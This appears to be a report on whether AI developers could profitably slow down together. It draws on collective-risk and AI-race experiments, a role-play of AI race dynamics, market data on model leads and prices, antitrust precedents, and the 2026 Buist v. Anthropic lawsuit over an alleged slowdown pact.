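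An equal share of the target is €20, so a member of a successful group who pays that share keeps €20. If the whole group pays nothing, each member keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. On average, paying nothing is therefore better than meeting the target at 10% and equally good at 50%.

Most groups missed the target. Even at a 90% risk, where paying was worth five times as much as gambling, only about half of them reached it. Racing might be the more profitable choice for developers who face a small yearly chance of disaster. It is more surprising that groups failed so often at a 90% risk, when they knew exactly how much they had to pay.

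Communication seems to help here as well. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports better outcomes in a similar game when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders ignored the messages. The benefit came from cooperative players, who kept contributing after the group had fallen behind.

### A disaster threshold that everyone knows

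Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran a version with less money at stake and more communication between players. Their 400 students, in Magdeburg, played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 that they could not spend. Each student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

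Each group played once for real money. The students first proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, neither of which was binding. After seeing everyone's proposals and pledges, they chose their purchases at the same time.

In a second treatment the loss was uncertain, and a computerised wheel set it between €10 and €20. In a third the threshold was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips with equal probability. In a fourth both were uncertain. The payoffs show why an uncertain threshold might matter:

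| What the group does | Payoff when the threshold is 150 | Expected payoff when the threshold is 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten buy an equal share of the safe total (15 or 20 chips each) | €32.50 | €30 |
| One member buys only the ten cheap chips and the rest buy their share: payoff of that member | €22.25 | €38 |
| Nobody buys any chips | €16 | €16 |

When the threshold is known to be 150, a member who contributes less than agreed causes the loss for the whole group, including themselves, so nobody gains by breaking a deal that the others keep. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, withholding ten chips raises the chance of the loss by only ten percentage points and saves the member €10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

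The students' behaviour changed just as sharply. When groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, 8 of 10 avoided the loss, and all 10 did when only its size was uncertain. In each of the two groups that failed, one member had bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the loss, and 16 of them had bought too few chips to avoid it wherever the wheel stopped.

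Students also kept their pledges less often when the threshold was uncertain. When they knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer. The average group in that treatment proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

### How much uncertainty is too much

In a second paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out where cooperation should fail. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, then one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. A member whose partners all pay their share will keep paying only if

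15/R ≥ 0.95

This means that R can be at most about 15.8. They tested the prediction with five ranges, using 100 students for each:

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

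In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. When the range widened from 10 chips to 20, no group escaped. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment, so those 200 students are probably the same people. The three middle rows are the new evidence, and the first two lie on either side of the predicted line.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes uncontrollable, so developers are much more like the groups in the last row than those in the first. The 2012 treatments also suggest that disagreements about where the danger begins matter more than disagreements about its severity, because uncertainty about where the disaster would begin ruined cooperation while uncertainty about how bad it would be did not harm it. However, the students in a group all knew the same odds, whereas developers with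 different beliefs about the danger may not want the same deal.

However, the line rises with the stakes, because it equals the possible loss divided by the net cost of a chip. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at about 158, and even the widest range would have fallen inside it. A loss of €95 would have been just enough. A developer that expects a disaster to destroy everything it owns has much more to lose, relative to the cost of restraint, than a student with €15 at risk. The experiments therefore don't show that an uncertain threshold rules out restraint by AI developers. A developer's incentive to show restraint depends on how far its restraint lowers the chance of disaster, multiplied by what it would lose.

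### Where the threshold results clash with the models

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace even though no single step past the safety threshold is sure to bring disaster, because they watch each other and respond to a breach. The students bought chips only once and then learned whether the disaster had happened, so the disaster itself was the only punishment.

If the students had played the 100-to-200 game year after year, the payoffs in the table would give C = 30, D = 38 and P = 16. The deal would then hold at any discount factor above 8/22, or about 0.36, which a patient player would easily meet. That calculation assumes that the group survives its losses and can see who cheated. So an uncertain threshold removes the case in which an agreement needs no monitoring, and developers, like a cartel, have to detect and punish cheating.

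Group size may also matter. With an uncertain threshold of 100 to 200, an expensive chip is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the same gap among AI labs competing for commercial leadership. In the model, each lab bears only part of the danger its speed adds, and each races harder when there are more labs. Barrett and Dannenberg used only groups of ten, so their experiments can't test the effect of group size, but they show that ten people can cooperate when each is clearly needed.

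AI developers could agree on an exact limit, for example on training computation. But crossing that limit wouldn't set off a disaster the way falling one chip short of 150 did in the experiment, so the limit would deter nobody unless it carried a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about climate treaties. They recommend copying the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries that stay outside it. If the lost trade costs more than a country gains by free riding, every country wants to join as long as the others do.

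Real negotiators also differ in wealth and in what they have at stake, while every student in these two experiments had the same budget. The study that repeated Milinski's game at a 90% risk also gave some groups unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60, and the result, according to its title, was an unjust division of the effort. A rich leader and poorer followers would have to settle who gives up what in a slowdown, whereas students with equal budgets can split the effort equally.

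### An AI race for a prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an experiment much closer to AI development. They recruited people online, told them they represented companies in a technological race, and paired them. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each player also earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the one who chose unsafe earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

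A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race but did not affect their rival's. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

For a race of nine rounds, the average length that these rules imply, the expected earnings work out as follows:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
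|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56.4% |

At a 10% maximum, racing together pays slightly more than restraint, as in the deadlock that Fudenberg and Koh describe. At 60% or 90% it pays far less, but participants' choices hardly changed. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. The eight-point gap between 10% and the other two treatments is hard to interpret, because the researchers added the 10% treatment later and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The gap was not significant after they controlled for nationality and other traits.

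The fourth column suggests why a high maximum risk had so little effect. A single unsafe step can win the whole prize from a careful rival, at a risk of only 10% even when the maximum is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of the game with four simple strategies, such as always choosing safe or copying the rival's last move. At a 90% maximum risk, its only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other. The model leaves out the strategy of taking one well-timed risk, which may be one reason real players were less careful than it predicts.

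A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round, controlling for the player's own last choice and position in the race. This kind of retaliation holds cartels together, but here it mostly spread risk-taking because so many players began by choosing unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. Being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices only when both players had just chosen safe, and that result was barely significant. When the player had just taken a risk, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han call these analyses exploratory and warn that they don't establish cause, but note that earlier contest experiments found people took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all.

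Behavior in a contest for a £2 prize is weak evidence of how a company would weigh a market worth billions. The design also leaves out the fear of a shared disaster that is supposed to make AI different, since a reckless winner harmed only itself. None of the experiments described here combines a single final prize with a disaster that strikes everyone, so none directly tests the hardest case in the models, a firm that expects to win outright and then stop racing.

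### Role-playing with secret moves

Both motives do appear together in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, though with less experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 people. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn the teams commit to their actions at the same time, and may keep their research or policies secret. A facilitator decides what happens next. When a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

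In the game, technology companies nearly always raced when research was public, and they often praised safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and deception was common. One company signed a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was finished, then secretly advanced it anyway. Teams that left negotiations to the end usually failed to find terms that suited both governments. Teams got the best results when they built trust early and agreed on strict verification.

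However, the race often had no single winner, because several teams tended to reach the most advanced AI in the same final turn. If any of their systems proved unsafe, the game ended badly. Leads didn't last, partly because stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. If real races went the same way, D would be smaller than a winner-take-all contest implies, but the danger would still be shared.

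The game's designers built some of this in. The rules let every team develop the same sequence of technologies, and facilitators sometimes announced a breakthrough as an independent discovery, which helps teams that are behind catch up. The three lead facilitators had also helped design the game, and they wrote up the lessons largely from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. One strength of these games is that the players were unusually close to the real decisions. In at least ten games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and four of the games took place at AI companies.

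## Market data on prices and on how long a lead lasts

In the experiments, researchers set the size of the prize and how much participants lost by holding back. For AI developers, the nearest substitute is market data, which can be used to test two of the disputed claims: that the leader takes everything, and that restraint does not raise prices.

### How often the leader changes

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) defines an "economic frontier" for AI as the best performance a buyer can get at a given price. Each month the OECD scores the language models on sale using an index of common benchmarks and finds the cheapest at each level of quality. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a place on it lasted only a few months.

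A mediocre model can be on this frontier if no equally good model is cheaper, so the OECD's figure does not mean that eight developers are tied for the most capable model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each remained the most capable model for about a year, but that the lead has changed much more often since April 2024. It also examines usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. The ten most popular models there in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them existed in February.

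Models lose their place in the market more often than companies do. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the new model took almost all its users from Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than from rivals. But companies lost their places too. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter usage peaked at about 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI then took a large share from both with a cheap coding model. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies that can switch easily, so these swings are probably larger than in the market as a whole.

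Large firms shifted their spending more slowly, but the shift was still large. Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. That is roughly the change from two equal sellers to five. US merger guidelines still class anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the market has few sellers, but OpenAI has not kept its early lead.

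Revenue has followed the same course. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) collected the companies' own figures. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from over $5 billion in August 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's was about $24 billion in March 2026. The comparison is rough because the companies may count sales through cloud providers differently. Leading hasn't guaranteed a profit either. Anthropic had the largest share of business spending in 2025, but it had operating losses of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

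A single winner is still possible in theory. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) presents a model in which a small advantage in capability lets the leader set a price that rivals can't match. Demirer and colleagues' data suggest that this has not happened across the whole market because different models lead in different uses. Within a single use, one developer can come close to taking all the usage. For translation, the concentration index was nearly 8,000, about what it would be if one developer had 89% of usage and another had the rest.

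### How far behind the followers are

Among models that trail the frontier, those with downloadable weights are the most closely measured. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by about four months on its general index. The lag is longer for some abilities, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

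In the earlier cartel example, a firm earns 10 a year under the deal. A firm that cheats earns 15 in the year of the breach, then 50 a year while its lead lasts if it breaks away successfully, and 6 a year once competition returns. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 100, while cheating for a nine-month lead is worth about 99 even to a firm certain of winning that lead, so only a longer lead would break the deal. Most of the measured lags are shorter than nine months, but they come from open races in which the followers never stopped working. A developer that broke a pause would also gain the time its rivals took to notice and restart. Four months of that added to a seven-month lead would be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

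A four-month lag also doesn't mean that followers overtake the leaders after four months. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index in June 2026, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. As long as the leaders keep improving their models, they can stay four months ahead indefinitely. If the leaders paused together, they would lose that lead unless the followers paused too.

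### What erodes a lead

Once one developer shows that a method works, others know it is worth pursuing. OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It raised the top score on the capability index used by Demirer and colleagues by about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 had. Several other developers then released reasoning models.

Followers can also use a technique called distillation, in which they send the leader's model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. This costs much less than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch, but it works only if the follower can use the leader's model. A developer that keeps its best model inside the company is therefore protected from distillation of that model.

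Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and California, where both companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. The market data can't separate this effect from the other two.

A pause would weaken all three mechanisms, because the leaders would produce fewer new results that could be published, copied or carried to another company. Followers might then need longer than their present lag to catch up, as the trailing country does in Gan's model.

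### What could make a lead permanent

The OECD warns that several forces could entrench today's leaders, including AI that improves AI. If a developer's best model speeds up work on the next one, a small lead can grow, and distillation won't help rivals if the developer never releases the model. The turnover figures are weak evidence about this case because they come from years when human researchers did most of the work. A four-month lead may be short at the pace of 2025 but very long if research runs several times faster.

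Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI's share of the stock would rise by a third every year. Entry at the top of the market may already be slowing. Demirer and colleagues counted ten developers of closed models in both April and December 2025, while the number of open-weight developers kept rising.

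The evidence on customer lock-in is mixed. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from the same provider. But in *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, says billions of dollars of business spending could shift between providers in a month when a new model came out. Both can be true if firms seldom leave a provider but often move work between the providers they already use. Developers are trying to make leaving harder. Anthropic, for example, has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will build AI systems with customers.

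In the spring of 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. These valuations don't settle whether one company will take the market, because investors might pay that much either if they expected the two to share it or if they gave each an even chance of a prize worth twice as much.

### What has happened to prices

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fast. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its initial level in two years. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for the whole market fell much less, by nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026, or by about half each year.

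The price customers paid stayed fairly steady through 2025. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the average input price on OpenRouter was about $1 per million tokens all year. Developers of closed models rarely cut the price of an existing model, and instead replaced it with a better one at the same price.

That pattern broke in the summer of 2026. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the changes, shown here in dollars per million tokens of input and output:

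| Model line | June or July 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna (small) | 1 / 6 | 0.10 / 0.50 |
| OpenAI Sol (middle) | 5 / 30 | 2 / 10 |
| Anthropic Opus (middle) | 5 / 25 | 4 / 20 |
| Anthropic Fable (top) | 10 / 50 | 10 / 50 |

The table omits a discount that matters a lot to customers who run AI agents. An agent rereads the whole conversation at each step, and developers charge a lower price for text the model has already processed. Anthropic cut that price by 75% for Fable, so Fable also became much cheaper to use.

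Woolf sees a tit-for-tat between the two companies, with outside pressure as well. According to an OpenAI chart, without the 80% price cut its small model would have been worse value than a Chinese open-weight model. There is less evidence that customers actually switched to such models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used open or Chinese models. The threat of switching may have been enough to bring prices down.

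On two indexes that Phillips cites, average prices paid also fell by about half from their 2026 peaks. Part of that fall came from customers choosing cheaper models and from a growing share of discounted tokens, so developers cut like-for-like prices by less than that.

### Whether the best model earns a premium

In early September 2026, the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic cost twice as much as Anthropic's middle model and about 50 times as much as OpenAI's smallest. This premium didn't last. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its top model, on 3 September, and on 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found about as good, at a fifth of the price. Anthropic similarly undercut its own top model within three weeks.

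Closed models as a group have a more durable price premium. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet had only about a quarter of OpenRouter usage in December 2025. Customers evidently value things the benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability, privacy or a familiar brand.

Whether a price cartel would pay depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. *State of AI* (2026) found that models costing 10% less had only about 0.5–0.7% more usage. This is weak evidence of how buyers respond to a price change, because expensive models also tend to be better. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, and found that a host charging 10% less got about 11% more usage. Much of that usage came from other hosts, so total usage must respond less when all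 prices change together. If a 10% change in all prices moves total usage by less than 10%, developers that raised their prices together would collect more revenue in the short run. A price cartel would therefore probably pay, but a slowdown would raise developers' revenue this way only if it raised prices.

### What scarce computing power does to prices

In the spring of 2026 developers could not serve everyone who wanted their models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and the investor Tunguz predicted that prices would rise. Developers mostly rationed access instead of raising prices. Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours, and OpenAI dropped its video model, as *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports. Prices then fell, partly because newer models needed less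 computing for the same work. Anthropic cited this to explain the lower price of Opus 5.5.

A shortage can keep prices as high as a cartel would, without any agreement. In the earlier example of two sellers whose price equals 24 minus their total sales, if a lack of chips limits each to 6 units, the price is 12 and each earns 72, the same as under the quota. If both then stop training and use the freed chips to serve 2 more units each, the price drops to 8 and each earns 64. Neither would hold back its extra units alone, because it would earn more by selling them.

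AI developers could move a lot of computing power from capability work to other uses. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, pacing more than doubles the computing power left for everything except capability work. A halt to training could therefore increase the output on the market, whereas a commodity cartel reduces it.

### Whether a halt to training would raise profits

No group of frontier developers has yet slowed down together, so there is no price effect to measure. Any estimate has to rely on the evidence above, and it depends on the timing. In the spring of 2026, when developers were turning customers away, chips freed by a slowdown would have brought in extra sales at existing prices. By August and September, businesses in Ramp's data were using more tokens but spending no more money, and extra supply then would more likely have pushed prices down.

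Stopping training would save less than it seems. Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure commitments over about a decade and must pay around 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity, according to reporting that Peterson cites. It could rent out idle chips, but the renters might be the rivals it was worried about.

The larger cost is delayed growth. In Peterson's main scenario, OpenAI's valuation makes sense if revenue grows 49% a year for ten years and investors discount future cash at 15% a year. If a one-year halt delayed all of this growth by a year, the company's value would fall by about 13%, or $113 billion, under the same formula. To justify the halt on financial grounds alone, OpenAI would have to believe that halting raised its chance of survival from, say, 80% to 92%. The estimate leaves out any savings and assumes that revenue stays flat during the halt, which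 is too pessimistic if customers are still finding new uses for existing models.

It also assumes that nobody outside the agreement catches up. If open-weight developers kept working, they would match the leaders' frozen models within perhaps four to twelve months, at about a tenth of the price. Some customers would stay with the leaders, as they do now, but the leaders would have no better model to justify their prices. Profits would shift towards the open-weight developers, the companies that host their models, and customers. This supports Doctorow's claim that a pact among American developers would need protection from Chinese models to be profitable.

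If every serious competitor joins the agreement, its effect on profits depends on whether progress mainly enlarges the market or mainly moves customers between developers. If progress mainly enlarges the market, both firms earn more by racing, which is the deadlock Fudenberg and Koh describe. Anthropic's ninefold growth in nine months fits this case. So does data Woolf cites from Vercel, a software company, whose customers' total spending rose even as the price per token fell by more than half from April 2026. If progress mainly moves customers, developers spend heavily to win the same money from each other, and a joint halt could raise profits. The two flat months in Ramp's data fit this case, but two months is too short a period to show that the market has changed.

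### Whether a halt to release would raise profits

A halt to release saves developers even less, because they would still pay for training but could not sell the result. They would also keep serving older models that need more computing for each answer. The price cuts that new launches force on everyone might pause, but perhaps only briefly, since OpenAI's 80% cut in July came without a new model.

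Followers would catch up with the models the leaders were selling, as they would in a halt to training, but not with the models the leaders had built. Without access to the hidden models, followers could not train on their outputs. The leaders' advantage in capability might even grow while their market position weakened, and each leader would have a stronger reason to start selling again.

A halt to release does have one advantage for stability, because rivals would learn of a breach the same day and could respond quickly with their own unreleased models. In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and later that month both companies released new mid-tier models on the same day. A developer that broke the halt might therefore have the market to itself for only a few days, whereas one that secretly broke a halt to training could gain months before its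 rivals restarted.

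## Legal cases on agreements to hold back technology

Companies in other industries have agreed to hold back a technology, or offered to stop advertising, without limiting how much each could sell. These cases show how restraint can be profitable without higher prices, and how the law can end such an agreement or help sustain it.

### Smog devices on American cars

By the early 1950s researchers had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. Devices that cut emissions made cars more expensive, and most of the benefit went to people other than the buyer. In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the country's four largest car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete over pollution-control equipment.

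According to the government, the companies had agreed to share patents without royalties, to publicise devices only jointly and to install them only on agreed dates. California law made exhaust devices compulsory once the state had approved at least two. In 1964 the car makers told the state that they could not install them before the 1967 model year. After the state approved four devices made by other companies, the car makers found that they could equip their 1966 models.

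The carmakers saved the cost of the parts and of competing on research, without having to raise car prices. A member that broke the agreement would have gained little, because few buyers would pay extra for cleaner air and the patent deal had removed any income from licences. In the repeated-game test, the payoff from defecting (D) was barely above the payoff from cooperating (C). Compliance was also easy to check, since a rival could buy a new car and look under the bonnet.

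Outside suppliers did more to undermine the deal than any member did. The lawsuit ended later in 1969 in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces without a finding of guilt. The car makers admitted nothing, but they promised not to conspire and agreed to license their existing patents royalty-free. The government never had to prove its account at trial.

### A limit on exhaust cleaning in Europe

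In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over how well their diesel cars would clean their exhaust. These cars inject a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Cleaning more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also shared estimates of average AdBlue consumption. Each company then knew that the others would not clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although the technology allowed it. The Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel.

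The companies avoided heavier tanks and spared their customers extra refills. Rivals could measure a tank as soon as a car went on sale, but they could not so easily measure how much AdBlue the car used on the road. The collusion ended in 2014, three years before the Commission's inspectors arrived. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel, while Volkswagen and BMW paid about €875 million between them.

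The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were lawful, including a standard design for the AdBlue filler neck. By that reasoning, AI developers run less legal risk if they agree on a common test for dangerous capabilities than if they agree on how capable their models may become.

### Cigarette advertising on television

Cigarette companies spent more than $200 million on American television and radio advertising in 1970. Much of this advertising won smokers from other brands, so the campaigns partly cancelled out, but a company that stopped alone would have lost customers. In 1964 the companies had adopted a voluntary code whose administrator could fine members up to $100,000. The code restricted the content of advertisements, such as appeals to young people, but not how much companies advertised. Lorillard, one of the large producers, left the code in 1966.

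In 1969 the cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress passed a ban instead, which took effect on 2 January 1971.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recorded a fall of about 30% in the companies' total spending on advertising and promotion, from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. Cigarette consumption per adult rose slightly over the next two years. One likely reason is that broadcasters, who had been obliged to balance cigarette advertisements with anti-smoking messages, now ran fewer anti-smoking messages. The companies saved money without losing sales or needing to raise prices.

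The saving was temporary, because the companies moved into magazines, billboards and promotions, and by 1975 they were spending $491 million. The ban has lasted more than fifty years. Anyone with a television can spot a breach, and broadcasters have their own reasons to obey because they need a government licence.

These cases support the idea that restraint can be profitable through lower costs alone. They also suggest that rivals can maintain it by themselves when breaking away earns little. This was true of the car makers, because buyers cared little about the technology being held back. Cigarette advertising won customers, and the cigarette companies' own code never limited spending on it. Customers pay for more capable AI models, so AI developers are closer to the cigarette companies. The sample is small, however, and it leaves out deals that collapsed quietly or that no authority discovered.

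The car makers' agreement also left the public breathing dirtier air, whereas an AI slowdown is meant to protect people outside the agreement. American antitrust law gives that difference little weight.

### How American courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges condemn some agreements per se, without asking why the companies made them or what effect they had. Price fixing, dividing up customers and limiting output usually fall into this group. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it.

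A joint pause looks like a limit on output, but the per se rule has exceptions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts may decline to apply the rule to an unfamiliar kind of arrangement, or where a product could not exist unless competitors agreed on some rules. Sports leagues are the standard example of the second exception, since teams must agree on the size of the field before they can sell a match. AI developers can sell their models without agreeing on anything, so they would have to rely mainly on the novelty of a pause.

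Persuading a court to apply the rule of reason might not be enough to save an agreement to hold back technology. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule that stopped its members from competing on price for a job, arguing that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, judges consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress has already decided that question.

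The Court's reasoning did not depend on the size of the danger, which weakens any reply from developers that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a badly designed bridge. Developers could more promisingly argue that a safety standard improves competition, for instance because customers buy more from an industry they trust. That might justify common tests and incident reports, but it is harder to argue that a halt to training improves competition.

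### Why an effective pause is easier to prosecute

Developers cannot easily drop the features that Felstead warns would prove an agreement. In the models, verification shortens the detection lag, notification lets rivals respond to a breach, and an agreed penalty lowers D. A lawyer who removed these features to protect a client would also remove most of what keeps the other developers from cheating.

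The mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing partly avoids the antitrust problem, because each developer signs a contract with the auditor and not with its rivals. Felstead thinks an independent auditor that applied objective tests, with no discretion, could help developers argue for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output, and a court might treat that as a joint restraint.

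OpenAI's charter contains an older example. The company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. The two companies would then have an agreement that limited output.

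Existing antitrust protections do not cover an agreement to pause AI development. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge research ventures by the rule of reason and successful plaintiffs can collect only their actual losses, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes that Congress amend the act to allow output restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, under a transparent and time-limited process. The paper's other model is a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. A similar exemption would cover safety research and warnings, which developers need to share, but not a joint decision to stop development.

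### The lawsuit of September 2026

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They filed the case on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They ask for an injunction and for treble damages, which are three times the loss that plaintiffs prove.

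Antitrust plaintiffs usually complain that a price went up. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the plaintiffs in this case argue that the price stayed the same while the product became worse than it would have been under competition, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If a slowdown made a $20 subscription worth $18, each subscriber would lose $2 a month, or $6 after damages are tripled. With ten million subscribers, the companies that agreed to the slowdown could owe $720 million a year without having raised any price.

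The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat a 12 September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the offer, and the approving replies from the heads of the other companies as acceptance. They also cite a July statement in which executives of three of the companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since then.

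Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies need not wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that the plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. If a court accepts this argument, companies will have a reason not to ask for permission.

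The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' fears about safety are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

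The plaintiffs' case has weak points. Public support for a slower pace is not obviously an agreement, since none of the quoted statements sets a speed, a date or a penalty. The plaintiffs concede that the effect on products has not yet appeared, because development takes months. OpenAI released its much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol seventeen days after the alleged agreement, which makes a loss to subscribers harder to show. The release does not disprove an agreement, because the model was surely in development earlier. Under the per se rule, the plaintiffs would not have to prove that the agreement harmed the market, but they would have to prove their own loss to collect damages.

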